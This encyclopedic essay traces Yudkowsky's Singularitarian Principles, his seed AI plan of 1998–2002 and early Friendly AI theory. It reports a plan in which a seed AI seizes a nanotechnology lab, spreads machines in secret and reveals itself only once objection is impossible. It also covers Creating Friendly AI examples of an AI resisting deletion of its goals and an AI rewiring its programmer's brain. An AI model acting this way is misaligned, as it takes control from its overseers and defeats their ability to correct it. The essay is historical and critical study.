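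Under the principle titled "Singularity", he allowed people to expect very different things, such as an economic boom that ends poverty, a planet rebuilt as computers with every human in a private paradise, or something nobody can predict. He thought these differences should hardly affect how people divided their efforts. The principle mattered to him because, he wrote, when people imagine the most intelligent being they can, they start to reshape themselves in its image. But his claim about effort holds only if any Singularity would be acceptable. If the outcome depends on how somebody designs an AI, a person who expects a superintelligence ought to work on its goals, while a person who expects an economic boom has no reason to.

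Ultratechnology means that the Singularity is a natural event that people bring about with technology. By Yudkowsky's test, pressing a button is technology and chanting a spell is magic. A new personal philosophy, however brilliant, can't count as greater-than-human intelligence because it doesn't improve the hardware. He was strict about this because thousands of stories and prophecies describe something that could pass for superhuman intelligence, and he thought the word "Singularity" would lose its meaning if it covered them all.

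Globalism required Singularitarians to share the fate of everyone else. Someone might try to cause a Singularity because they believe the first person to upload, meaning to transfer their mind to a computer, will control everything and exclude the rest of humanity, and they want to be that person. Yudkowsky called such a person a posthumanist, not a Singularitarian. He compared "Singularitarian" with "libertarian", which doesn't describe someone who wants liberty only for themselves. Motives were irrelevant, so a Singularitarian could be seeking godhood, provided they believed it was available to everyone.

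An Extropian who wrote as den Otter defended the private Singularity. In a message in March 1999, he said he would rather have no Singularity than one that put him at the mercy of posthuman gods. He thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay it until he himself could transcend, because nobody can predict what a Power other than oneself will do. In a second message the same day, he proposed a small contract group whose members would pool their brains and money and transcend at the same time.

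Yudkowsky answered den Otter on selfish grounds. If Powers are hostile, only the first person to become one survives. With six billion people alive, the average chance of being first is one in six billion, and he thought even den Otter's chance could not exceed one in a hundred. Everyone would also have a motive to sabotage everyone else. A selfish person therefore does better to hope for an AI that upgrades everybody, as long as the chance of getting one is higher than his own chance of becoming a Power first.

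That comparison leaves out den Otter's preferred option of slowing everyone down and staying alive in the meantime. Yudkowsky rejected delay because of his forecasts. He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI (one that starts below human level and redesigns itself) was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance. No such war came, so people had more time than he thought.

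Globalism is also a weaker commitment than it seems. A person who expects the Singularity to exterminate humanity can satisfy it by expecting to die too, without asking anyone else's permission. Yudkowsky was confident that forces of this size would affect all humans in the same way. But Bostrom had argued in 1998 that builders can choose a superintelligence's values, and if so, they can choose values that favour themselves. Yudkowsky came closer to recognising this in a sentence he probably added later, which says that a Friendly AI might respect individual choices. He still assumed that it would then respect the choices of every sentient mind.

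### Apotheosis, Intelligence and Independence

Apotheosis was the hope that every human being could grow forever in mind, intelligence and strength of personality. Yudkowsky meant it to motivate altruists as well as transhumanists. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that he could accept the reality of child abuse, old age, poverty and torture because he was working to end all of them permanently. He insisted that this was not a promise, since the superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up for spare atoms.

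Yudkowsky first suggests that superintelligences which did this might be right, in which case humans who understood the issues would agree and commit suicide. That was his position in 1998, and in March 1999 he was still writing that with enough superintelligence he would arrive at the same truth whatever ideas he started with. In the next paragraph, he writes that he was once sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He now marks this as "probably true", and marks as "unknown" whether such ethics would take the form of kindness and love.

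He then adds that if there is no objective morality, Apotheosis is the meaning he would choose. This is a substantial change from his earlier argument for haste, which had treated all outcomes as equal in that case. Because he now preferred one outcome to another, he had a reason to care what a superintelligence would do if it found no objective good to serve.

Under the principle of Intelligence, Yudkowsky explained why he trusted smarter minds. He said that neither a Neanderthal nor his own past selves could have followed his argument. He believed that at least as many fundamental arguments remained undiscovered as he had already found, and that he was likely to be wrong without them. He also thought that anyone who argues against the authority of intelligence concedes the point by using an argument that less intelligent beings could never have invented. His reasoning is a good reason to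 be humble about present beliefs, and it makes it plausible that a superintelligence would know more about ethics than any human, but it gives no reason to think that the superintelligence would act on what it knew. More modestly, the principle was also meant to guard against fanaticism by giving "That's stupid" priority over any ideology, including Singularitarianism.

Independence means that each person treats the Singularity as a personal goal and would carry on even if every other Singularitarian died. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill, so Alice gives Bob a million dollars and Bob hires Carol. In his view, nobody owes anyone gratitude or obedience, since each is using the others to reach their own goal. He thought human instincts about leaders and followers suited hunter-gatherer politics and got in the way of achieving things. He called the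 principle controversial, warned that it might reflect his own philosophy more than the other principles did, and said it remained to be seen how well it would work in practice.

### The argument against waiting

Solidarity is the claim that the Singularity is in the interest of humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky's case for it runs as follows:

1. Humanity can't continue forever with minds at the human level. Within a thousand years or so somebody will enhance a brain or create an AI, whatever the safeguards, and in a million years even evolution would produce a superintelligence.
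2. A young species can destroy itself first, most probably in a war fought with nanotechnology.
3. So someone will sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can choose only which comes first.
4. An intelligence can have a conscience, so people can rely on it "not being blindly destructive".
5. Humanity's best chance is therefore to create the Singularity as fast as possible.

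Yudkowsky's reliance on conscience comes from his earlier thinking. Bostrom's bench-making superintelligence isn't blind, but it would be as deadly as any weapon. If such a machine is possible, building a superintelligence first helps only if its builders know how to give it good goals. The phrase "sooner or later" also gives no date. Something that is bound to happen within a thousand years is no reason to hurry this decade unless a superweapon is close, and Yudkowsky relied on his forecasts about nanotechnology to argue that one was.

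Yudkowsky supported the first step with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. He argued that if a species could stay at the human level indefinitely, some earlier one would have filled the universe, including Earth. But a superintelligence would presumably spread too. He acknowledged that he could think of no outcome, from complete success to complete failure, that was consistent with the empty skies. If none is, the paradox is not evidence for one outcome over another.

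Yudkowsky then asked what anyone would gain by waiting. He had raised this on the list in September 1998, writing that some generation would have to face the choice between Singularity and extinction, so there was no point in putting it off. In the Principles he argued that delay would leave humanity with the same options and condemn many living people to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die during each year of delay.

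The cost is real, but the conclusion follows only if waiting does nothing to improve the odds. Suppose that N people are alive, that D of them die each year, and that a Singularity saves everyone with probability p and otherwise kills them all. Going ahead now saves pN people on average. Waiting a year, and raising the probability by d, saves (p + d)(N − D). With six billion people and 55 million deaths a year, waiting is better if d is more than about 0.9% of p. If p is 30%, the most that Yudkowsky gave humanity in 1999, one more year is worth its cost if it adds about three-tenths of a percentage point. This counts only people already alive. Counting future generations makes waiting more attractive, and the risk of some other catastrophe in the meantime makes it less so. (Bostrom later studied the question of timing in much more detail.)

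Other Singularitarians did think the odds would improve. Worley, in *Singularitarian FAQ*, an undated guide for newcomers, wrote that an AI created at that time would very probably be unfriendly, dumb or evil, and that the danger would shrink considerably within a few years. On those assumptions, waiting a year would gain far more than three-tenths of a point. Worley still saw no reason to delay, because a quick Singularity would save millions of lives and the same research made the Singularity both nearer and safer. That is a good argument for doing the research, but it doesn't show that anyone should switch on the machine at the first opportunity.

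Yudkowsky also considered the worst case, a "Shiva-Singularity" in which people knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including the Singularitarians. He thought even this might still be a goal that everyone could share. Dying in the creation of something better seemed to him much less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. He ranked it well below Apotheosis, and he recommended thinking about it partly because a possibility is less frightening once a person has faced it.

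This argument needs a standard by which the successor is better. There may be one if an objective good exists and the superintelligence serves it, but if the superintelligence makes park benches, humanity has died for nothing. The comparison with old age is also misleading, because people who die of old age can leave children and unfinished work to others. A Singularity that is certain to kill everyone also undermines Yudkowsky's own argument against delay, because putting it off for a century would lose no human lives and would give billions of people time to live theirs. Yudkowsky offered no evidence that humanity would share the goal, and Damien Sullivan had already made clear in 1996 that he did not share it.

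### Nonsuppression

Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to "a planetwide and very short war", but he opposed any ban or regulation of it. This principle of nonsuppression grew out of an exchange on the Extropians list on 1 September 1999, when Edwin Evans said that he wouldn't object if governments outlawed assemblers, proposed machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Evans thought a ban could be quite effective because the work took so much money and organisation. Around the same time, den Otter was calling on his website for people to monitor research on conscious AI and curb it if necessary. Yudkowsky (1999) replied to both of them in *Principle of Nonsuppression* and tentatively suggested making nonsuppression a Singularitarian principle. den Otter asked whether he was trying to monopolise the definition of "Singularitarian".

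By the time of the Principles he was surer, and he gave four reasons:

- For every person who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, someone else probably loves nanotechnology and fears AI. If they sabotage each other, less far-sighted organisations will end up in charge. He called this a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- A ban in the western democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists.
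- Fear spreads. Anyone who pushed for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill" that covered AI as well.
- Human beings can't trust themselves to know which technologies to stop. Nanotechnology might turn out to be necessary for the hardware of an AI.

He allowed suppressing a project in self-defence if it had deliberately moved against one's own. The rule therefore only forbade suppressing another project first.

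The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't fit the case he had in mind. In that game, each side gains by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In his case, cooperation means each side builds the technology it favors. Someone who expects AI to exterminate humanity would rather see both technologies banned than both built, and so has no reason to cooperate. The truce appeals only to people who already think bans will fail.

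That makes the argument depend mostly on the claim about outlaws. The claim is convincing for anything that a few people can make in secret, but weaker for work that needs as much money and organisation as Evans described. den Otter brought up nuclear weapons, saying that without limits on their spread "we probably wouldn't be here right now". Yudkowsky replied that he fully supported suppressing the spread of a dangerous technology and opposed only suppressing its creation, a distinction he kept in the Principles. He added in the same message that once Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, had succeeded, he would want it to conquer the world immediately so that nobody else could get the technology, and that he thought the "good guys" should have done the same with nuclear weapons.

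Yudkowsky left the conquest out of the Principles, and it is hard to reconcile with them. If people can't trust themselves to decide which technology to stop, they can hardly decide who should rule the world with it. The distinction is also difficult to apply, since preventing a second country from getting a weapon often means suppressing its research. Yudkowsky later gave up Nonsuppression for AI and called for an international halt.

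### The charge of religion

Critics have mocked the Singularity as the "rapture of the nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven. The science journalist John Horgan opened his Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, by describing Yudkowsky as a smart person whose beliefs he found preposterous. He said the same of the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. In *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, argued that unsettling technological change drives people to a "transcendental turn", in which they look to technology for the kind of unlimited powers that believers attribute to God. He thought no technology could provide such powers, and that people should find meaning in their dependence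 on one another.

Yudkowsky anticipated the charge that Singularitarianism was a religion. He wrote that the Singularity was a natural event, that nobody had authority over other Singularitarians, and that the Principles were "not articles of faith". He allowed religious motives as long as they didn't affect the engineering. Ideally, someone who thought the Singularity would trigger Armageddon would mention it once and then keep quiet, and someone whose real aim was Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist. Yudkowsky said he would use a magical ritual to create an AI if he were convinced he had found one, though judging from history he didn't expect it to work. When John Grigg joked in September 2000 that believers should be "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky told him that this was not a cult and referred him to the Principle of Independence.

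The Singularitarian Principles offer a good answer to the comparison with the rapture. The Singularity depends on engineers rather than the supernatural, and under Globalism unbelievers share in whatever happens, whereas the rapture benefits only believers. The Alignment Forum entry once made the same point, saying that believers could expect no long-term advantage over anyone else.

Yudkowsky's denial of authority is less convincing, because he had acquired the word "Singularitarian", written its definition and decided who could join the list. He also urged Singularitarians to regard anyone who violated the principle of Ultratechnology as a "poser". Worley described the Principles as just Yudkowsky's ideas, but also as qualities that almost all Singularitarians have "(or should, anyway ;-))". Yudkowsky had carefully distinguished a natural event, which happens because people make it happen,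 from destiny, which happens whatever they do, but Worley told newcomers to care about the Singularity because it was inevitable.

Carrico's criticism concerns what the belief does for the people who hold it, and the Principles support him. Yudkowsky wrote that trying to save the world had freed him from the background guilt of living in a rich country, and that he could look any abused child or cancer patient squarely in the eye. He hoped for life without end, and he had tried to remodel his personality on an imagined superior being. But a comforting forecast can still be true, and the objections that bear on its truth are those that Hanson, More and Bostrom had raised about growth and goals. A fair test of whether these beliefs were articles of faith is whether Yudkowsky could give them up, and by April 2001 he had already begun to doubt that a superintelligence would be kind.

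## The plan to build a seed AI, 1998 to 2002

Yudkowsky already had a design for an AI meant to bring about the Singularity when he wrote the Singularitarian Principles. On 7 September 1998, during the list debate about Vinge, he announced an unfinished version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* (alternatively titled "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps") and thanked Max More for provoking it. More had doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to anything greater. Yudkowsky tried to list every property of a self-improving AI that affected the answer, and realised that the list needed its own page.

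In May 2000 Yudkowsky announced version 2.0a by writing, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." A more academic account followed in 2002 and was printed as *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) in a book Goertzel co-edited. *The Plan to Singularity*, from January 2000, covers which software to write first, who would pay for it, how to deal with opposition and when to finish. The surviving copy is version 1.0.10, last modified on 25 April 2001.

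### How the AI was supposed to improve itself

Yudkowsky explained in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* that a seed AI has to be able to understand and rewrite its own source code to redesign itself. In April 1999 Lyle Burkhead, a list member, suggested that self-improvement could go at its own pace. Yudkowsky replied that it had to run away, because otherwise even human-level AI would take "eight centuries of programming". He was therefore counting on self-improvement to do most of the work of building even a human-level AI.

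The AI's native skill was to be programming. People have a visual cortex, so they see objects without effort, but they have no inborn sense for code and must work through it line by line. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter and wanted to give the AI a "codic cortex". In *What is a codic cortex?*, posted to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (2000) stressed that it would see code, not write it. For example, if a line of code followed a pointer without checking that the pointer led anywhere, the AI would notice this as directly as a person notices the edge of a knife. One way to build such a sense would be to run each line on perhaps a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, and give the AI the overall pattern of results.

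From these perceptions the AI would form concepts, such as the abstract shape of the game tic-tac-toe. Only then could it work in the other direction, from a concept to a new program. The model for this was David Marr's description of vision as a series of stages between the flat image on the retina and a solid object, including one he called "2½-D". In June 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that AI needed "2.5D code".

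He did not think Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had anything like this. It searched a huge number of positions but did not detect patterns that recurred across the search. Kasparov had no chess cortex either, but he had an ordinary visual cortex and very powerful concepts about what he saw on the board. A codic cortex would likewise be useless without the rest of a mind.

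Yudkowsky planned to build that mind out of domain modules, or "domdules", each of which would give the AI four abilities in one subject:

- Represent: hold data structures that mirror the things in the subject.
- Notice: detect simple facts about them, such as similarities and likely causes.
- Understand: connect those facts to goals and to the other modules.
- Invent: start with a goal and create a design that achieves it.

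A programmer who wanted an AI accountant would write a module for cash flow, and the AI would apply its existing knowledge of how to spot anomalies to the new subject. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky divided the mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

The self-improvement would then go roughly like this:

1. Programmers write the first architecture by hand. They explain every part of it to the AI in a form it can use, including the reasoning behind the design.
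2. The AI learns to translate between programming languages and the machine instructions that a processor runs. It becomes a self-optimizing compiler, able to rewrite its own program so that it runs faster.
3. It learns to judge designs for a mind by how well they would represent, predict and manipulate reality, and it begins to invent better ones.
4. Each better design makes it a better designer. Near the human level, its intelligence rises sharply.

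The third step is the difficult one. A compiler that optimizes itself gets faster once, but if it runs again on the result, there is little left to improve. Yudkowsky saw this problem and expected the self-optimizing stage to produce a program that was superbly efficient and had some new tricks, but still could not do science or discuss philosophy. To go further, the AI would need "a fundamental spark of creativity", which he wrote that the builders would add, without explaining how. He thought it unlikely that the AI would stop at the human level. He reasoned that Cro-Magnons make better programmers than Neanderthals, so an AI that reached human intelligence should become much better at programming and keep going. If it did stop there, the builders would probably have to tell the public about their human-level AI and hope for the best.

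Robin Hanson was one of two list members who had already questioned the approach. During the 1998 debate he argued that if AI needed only half a dozen great insights, somebody could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as the experts. He thought this was plainly false, and concluded that progress must depend on many small insights that take years to accumulate. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to evolution, citing new genetics research which suggested that evolution does not work only through tiny mutations. The analogy doesn't explain why nobody could write the page.

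A year later, Hal Finney warned that the further a designer goes without practical tests, the more likely an early mistake is to ruin the whole design. Yudkowsky said he didn't object to tests or toy problems, but that a researcher had to attack a toy problem with a complete mind, even if it was a toy mind. This made Finney's advice hard to follow, because nobody could test the theory until they had built some version of every part.

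### Eurisko, the best existing example

Yudkowsky saw a precedent for seed AI in Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases", and it could apply them to each other. It might change that rule to "investigate cases that are nearly extreme", try the new version and keep it if it worked better. It therefore improved part of its own way of thinking, as a seed AI would do on a much larger scale.

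Eurisko also did useful work in unrelated fields, from games to computer chip design. In 1981 it designed a fleet that won a national tournament of a space war game. Lenat regularly reviewed its results and steered it, though, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

In the Plan, Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best existing AI and the only real attempt at an artificial mind. He thought other successful programs had each captured only one facet of thought. He found this "oddly comforting", because it meant that AI did not have a long history of failed attempts at minds. He concluded from Lenat's papers that the main talent a designer needed was the willingness to write all the features a mind requires, even if that took an enormous amount of work. But nobody had turned Eurisko into anything more general in nearly twenty years. Lenat had moved on in 1984 to Cyc, a project to enter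 common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Eurisko showed that a program could improve its own heuristics for a while with a person's help, but it gave no evidence that the improvement would keep going.

### From a programming language to a superintelligence

Yudkowsky worked out the route by starting from the finished seed AI and asking what would have to exist before it. Before dawn on 28 April 1999, he wrote in his notes that he might be able to map "the full Path to the Singularity". In order of construction, the main stages were:

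1. Flare, a programming language. Programs and data would both use XML, a text format that labels each piece of information, so that people and AIs could attach notes to any part of a program.
2. Aicore One, an open-source AI with hand-written modules and at least as much self-improvement as Eurisko. It would help programmers find bugs and move software from one language to another.
3. Aicore Two, whose copies would share useful heuristics over the internet in a "Planetary AI Pool".
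4. The self-optimizing compiler, an idea Yudkowsky credited to another list member, Dan Clemmensen.
5. Aicore Three, which would learn to connect its own modules and start improving its own code.
6. Elisson, the full seed AI.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had no finished design for Flare, only half a megabyte of notes, and accused himself of "aggravated vaporware". He also worried that the AI pool would find all the easy improvements in its first two days and nothing interesting after that. Hanson had made a similar objection to runaway growth in general, but Yudkowsky raised it only as a threat to the pool's commercial appeal.

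The plan for the last stage changed over a few months. In August 1999 Yudkowsky imagined seed AI code running on a worldwide network of computers and taking over a poorly secured laboratory at Zyvex, the nanotechnology company. He wrote that it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic". By the time of the Plan he had given up on running the AI across the internet, because such a public project would attract protests and regulation. The Singularity Institute would instead use whatever computers it had in its basement, or quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days. The basement would also hold a small nanotechnology laboratory with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins.

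Yudkowsky guessed that a superintelligence could get from this equipment to full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days. Its machines would then spread in secret until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. The AI would reveal itself only then, when it was too late for humanity as a whole to object. He warned that he was no expert on nanotechnology and "could be totally off base".

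### Money, publicity and the law

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he wanted to give the core software away, as the developers of Linux had done. Volunteers would help improve it, and an industry would then grow around it. He proposed selling "mundane AI" that makes software cheaper to write, instead of making the usual promise of AI that replaces experts. He noted that information technology already accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States. Each improvement that businesses paid for would also bring the AI closer to understanding its own code.

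He expected the money for the institute to come mainly from rich individuals in Silicon Valley, where he hoped to start a "Silicon Crusade". Legal work to set up a nonprofit would cost between $1,000 and $12,000. With $100,000 to $1 million, the institute could pay for one or two projects. About $10 million would pay for full development teams, and $100 million to $1 billion might get the AI finished in time. He ruled out venture capital because investors would probably insist on keeping the software proprietary.

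Publicity was delicate because he was planning "to take apart the world on the molecular level". He advised Singularitarians to introduce the idea gently and keep the more shocking material on websites for readers who sought it out. Under his ethical rule, "invariance under the whole story", a writer could leave out the scale of the change as long as the reasons and hopes in the article stayed the same once the reader learned the rest. For example, a writer who expected an AI to rebuild the Solar System could not describe a few modest superhumans helping out with science.

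The rule does forbid outright lies. But many readers would object mainly to the scale, since someone who supports the search for new medicines has not agreed to dismantling the Earth.

Yudkowsky thought a complete ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States, but he wanted the project to be ready for one. He suggested keeping copies of all the work in several countries, moving to Australia or China if the law became too inconvenient, and if necessary going underground with anonymous programmers and encrypted code. He published these plans on the same day as his principle of Nonsuppression, which was that Singularitarians should not hold back other people's technology.

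He also wanted to protect the engineers from their own institute. His "nightmare scenario" was a board of wealthy donors who lost their nerve when the AI was ready, or insisted on adding something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. When he asked who should settle the deepest questions about the AI's programming, he first answered, "Well, me, of course." His more impartial answer was whoever understood the AI best. The institute would publish its accounts, including everyone's salary, and staff would have the right to leave with the code and start a new institute.

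Yudkowsky argued that these were engineering questions. If Singularitarians could decide them by vote, he saw no reason why a government could not claim the same right. But knowing how an AI works does not tell an engineer what the AI should do with six billion people, most of whom would reasonably expect a say. Yudkowsky could treat the choice as technical because he still expected the AI to work out the right goals for itself.

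### The race against nanotechnology

The deadline came from the fear of a war fought with self-copying molecular machines. On 25 March 1999 den Otter quoted Yudkowsky's forecasts in full while replying to them:

| Event | Earliest date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| A seed AI passes the human level | 2006 | 2020 |
| War with nanotechnology | 2003 | before 2015 |
| The first human becomes a Power | 2025 | 2040 |

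The war comes before the AI in both columns, so on these forecasts humanity would probably lose the race unless somebody changed the dates, which was the purpose of the Plan. In September, Yudkowsky again gave 2020 for the first transhuman AI and marked it "CRNS", meaning "Current Rate No Singularity". He thought people could speed up AI much more easily than quantum computing, because AI work needed little equipment beyond a desktop computer and a compiler. The Plan therefore aimed to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He chose these dates because he thought they would probably come before the weapons, though he did not consider them the most likely.

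The table also shows why Yudkowsky no longer favoured enhancing humans, which he had ranked first in 1996. By 1999 he thought any major enhancement would have to begin in infancy, which would take too long. He also thought that turning a person into a Power would require far more advanced nanotechnology than building a weapon that could destroy the world. By contrast, in January 2000 he thought an AI could run on Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM was planning.

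Yudkowsky was not sure that the AI would be kind. That March he called how the Powers would treat humanity "a fifty-fifty coinflip", but he thought this chance of a happy outcome was ten times larger than the chance of all the others combined. If the choice was between a Power and self-copying machines that consume everything, he wrote, "I'll take my chances on the benevolence of the Power."

den Otter thought he had misjudged the relative dangers. Nanotechnology was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and a Power would be far more dangerous than any of them. He suggested escaping to Mars, which Yudkowsky dismissed as impossible in the time available. Burkhead told them both that they were as out of touch with reality as Scientologists. Yudkowsky replied that the chance of the Earth being destroyed was obviously at least 1%, so why not 10%, 70% or 95%? No law of nature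 protects people from their own mistakes.

This is a fair answer to someone who rules out disaster because it sounds absurd, but it gives no reason to choose 70% over 10%, and the case for haste depended on the higher number. As evidence that nanotechnology was advancing quickly, he wrote in the Plan that researchers could move single atoms, IBM had spelled its name in xenon, and *Time* and *Business Week* were covering the field. None of this is close to a machine that can copy itself, and by 2015 nobody had built one. The coin flip was attractive only if the alternative was near-certain destruction. Without the deadline, there was time to learn how to build an AI whose kindness did not depend on luck.

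### What became of the plan

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its official mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 1 September, Yudkowsky had added a note to the Plan declaring large parts of it obsolete. He explained that a better understanding of seed AI might make the job cheaper. The institute might not need an industry after all, and it no longer intended to publish its code. A private research team would build the AI in three stages, with the old plan as a fallback.

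In January Yudkowsky had written that a private effort would probably be too slow, but by September he was relying on one. To justify the change he had no new program, only the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which was the situation Finney had warned about. In October the institute's website gave a best guess that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

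In July 2001, the institute started a project to build Flare under a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin, but cancelled it in 2003. In April of that year, Yudkowsky was still looking for bright programmers and an executive director. The institute never built Aicore or Elisson, and it had already begun to turn its attention to the AI's goals, the subject of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001).

The idea of a seed AI outlasted the plan to build one. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) surveyed different kinds of self-improving software and the limits that the theory of computation places on them. Yudkowsky became more modest about his own design, and in July 2006 he told the SL4 list, a successor to the earlier discussions, that many of his opinions had changed since the 2002 paper. He still thought the paper was "a decent hypothesis"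 about how human intelligence evolved, which is a much weaker claim than having a theory for building an AI.

The design was based on the assumption that people would have to write the parts of a mind by hand. In the Plan, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that AI could come from "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". The capable AI systems of the 2020s were built in a way much closer to the one he rejected. Their developers wrote fairly short training programs, which adjusted billions of numbers in a neural network until it became good at predicting text and then at carrying out tasks. The networks learned to program largely from code that people had already written, and nobody wrote a codic cortex or a module for causes.

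Yudkowsky was also right that programming would become one of AI's strongest skills and that companies would pay for AI that made software cheaper to produce. He expected chips with a thousand small processors to become useful once software could take advantage of them, and neural networks run on chips of that kind. He foresaw people telling computers what to do in ordinary language, although he wrote that "there is no way" this could happen before the self-optimizing compiler.

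The larger difference is in how such a system could improve itself. Elisson could have read its whole mind in its source code, with explanations from its programmers. A neural network's abilities are in the numbers, which nobody wrote and which are very hard to interpret, so an AI that reads its own training program learns little about how it thinks. It can help write a better training program for its successor, but someone then has to run that program on more processors than most basements could hold and test the result.

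## From any superintelligence to Friendly AI, 2000 to 2003

Yudkowsky had planned to let the seed AI work out the right goals for itself. During 2000 he began to study how programmers could give it goals instead, and by about the end of 2002 he had concluded that his original design would have wiped out humanity. He described this change in a series of essays in 2008. In one of them, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he warned that he wasn't sure what order the events came in, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. His papers and messages from the time are better evidence, and they differ from the essays in a few places.

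### A plan in case morality was not objective

Until 2000 Yudkowsky wanted any superintelligence, as fast as possible, by any method that might work. He first added Friendly AI to this strategy as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless", as he describes it in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008). Once he had this fallback, he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and then a 20% chance, without feeling that the Singularity was lost.

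Yudkowsky's 2001 writing shows a bigger change. In April he sent the Extropians list a draft of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for comment, and on 15 June the Singularity Institute published the nearly book-length result. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that he had spent a year or two acting entirely on the possibility of an objective morality, meaning moral truths that could be proved without assuming any others. He had since gone back to ordinary altruism and now considered objective morality just one of the possibilities.

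Yudkowsky changed his mind when he realised that an AI might need some moral content from its programmers before it could find even an objective morality. He could then accept, as in the revised Singularitarian Principles, that some outcomes would be better than others even if no objective morality existed. This removed the central step in his 1997 argument for haste, although he recalled in 2008 that his 2001 self had not admitted any important mistake.

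Yudkowsky had also begun to think of AI as dangerous. He wrote that Douglas Lenat had taken a real though tiny risk in switching on Eurisko, a program that improved its own rules of thumb, because its only safeguard was that it couldn't take off. Manhattan Project physicists had calculated whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered Eurisko a risk at all, and he found this disturbing.

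### Goals that can be wrong

Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as AI that would benefit people and not harm them, and would continue to do so as it became far more intelligent than they were. He ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because they would fail in the long run. He also assumed that nobody could restrain a superintelligence by force. Safety therefore depended on the AI's goals, and the programmers were likely to make mistakes with those.

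Fixed goals make such mistakes permanent. Suppose an AI has three final goals and a programmer tries to delete the third. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue only two goals if it allows the change, and all three if it refuses. Refusing is better by its current goals, so it resists, even if it is neither hostile nor afraid of death.

The problem doesn't arise for subgoals, which are only means to something else. An AI that takes a certain road to reach the airport has no reason to stay on it after learning that it leads elsewhere. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to hold its final goals in the same provisional way. He called this "external reference semantics": the AI's description of its goal is a hypothesis about something outside itself, and the hypothesis can be wrong. He compared three ways an AI might represent what it is trying to do:

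- It tries to satisfy whatever its concept "Friendliness" contains. It can then succeed by replacing the contents with something easier.
- It tries to achieve a fixed list of things, such as fulfilling requests and not violating people's wishes. It gains nothing by editing the list, but it will defend the list against programmers who find an error in it.
- It tries to achieve the thing that the list is an attempt to describe. Editing the list doesn't help it, and it has a reason to accept a better list.

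If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Uncertainty about the description makes no difference to most decisions, since it affects every option equally. It matters when an action would cut the AI off from its programmers. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can't tell which of two descriptions is right has a 50% chance of choosing correctly by itself and a 90% chance if it asks. It therefore has a reason to stay in touch with the programmers, even if no rule requires it to obey them.

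He warned that attaching probabilities to goals would not be enough to achieve this. If certain keystrokes just make a goal stronger or weaker, the AI's real goal may be the keystrokes. He illustrated the danger with four imaginary conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mummy and daddy. The first AI sets out to turn the universe into copies of the programmer and ignores his protests, because changing its goals would mean fewer copies. The second aims at the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, and offers to rewire his brain so that he is completely satisfied. The third accepts the correction but has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth asks before acting, because it has learned that a ten-second delay does far less harm than a mistake.

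### How a correction counts as evidence

Yudkowsky worked through a case with numbers. An AI thinks it 90% likely that some action, X, is Friendly. It also believes that its programmers know what Friendliness is, that they usually comment on what they notice, and that they seldom get it wrong. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the AI expects the following:

| | Programmer says X is Friendly | Programmer says X is unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
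|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Chance that X is Friendly, given the response | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

If the programmer calls X unFriendly, only 9,009 of the worlds remain possible, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them. After that one statement, the AI goes from 90% confidence that X is Friendly to 99.9% confidence that it is unFriendly. If the programmer says nothing, the AI becomes slightly more confident that X is Friendly, because programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad.

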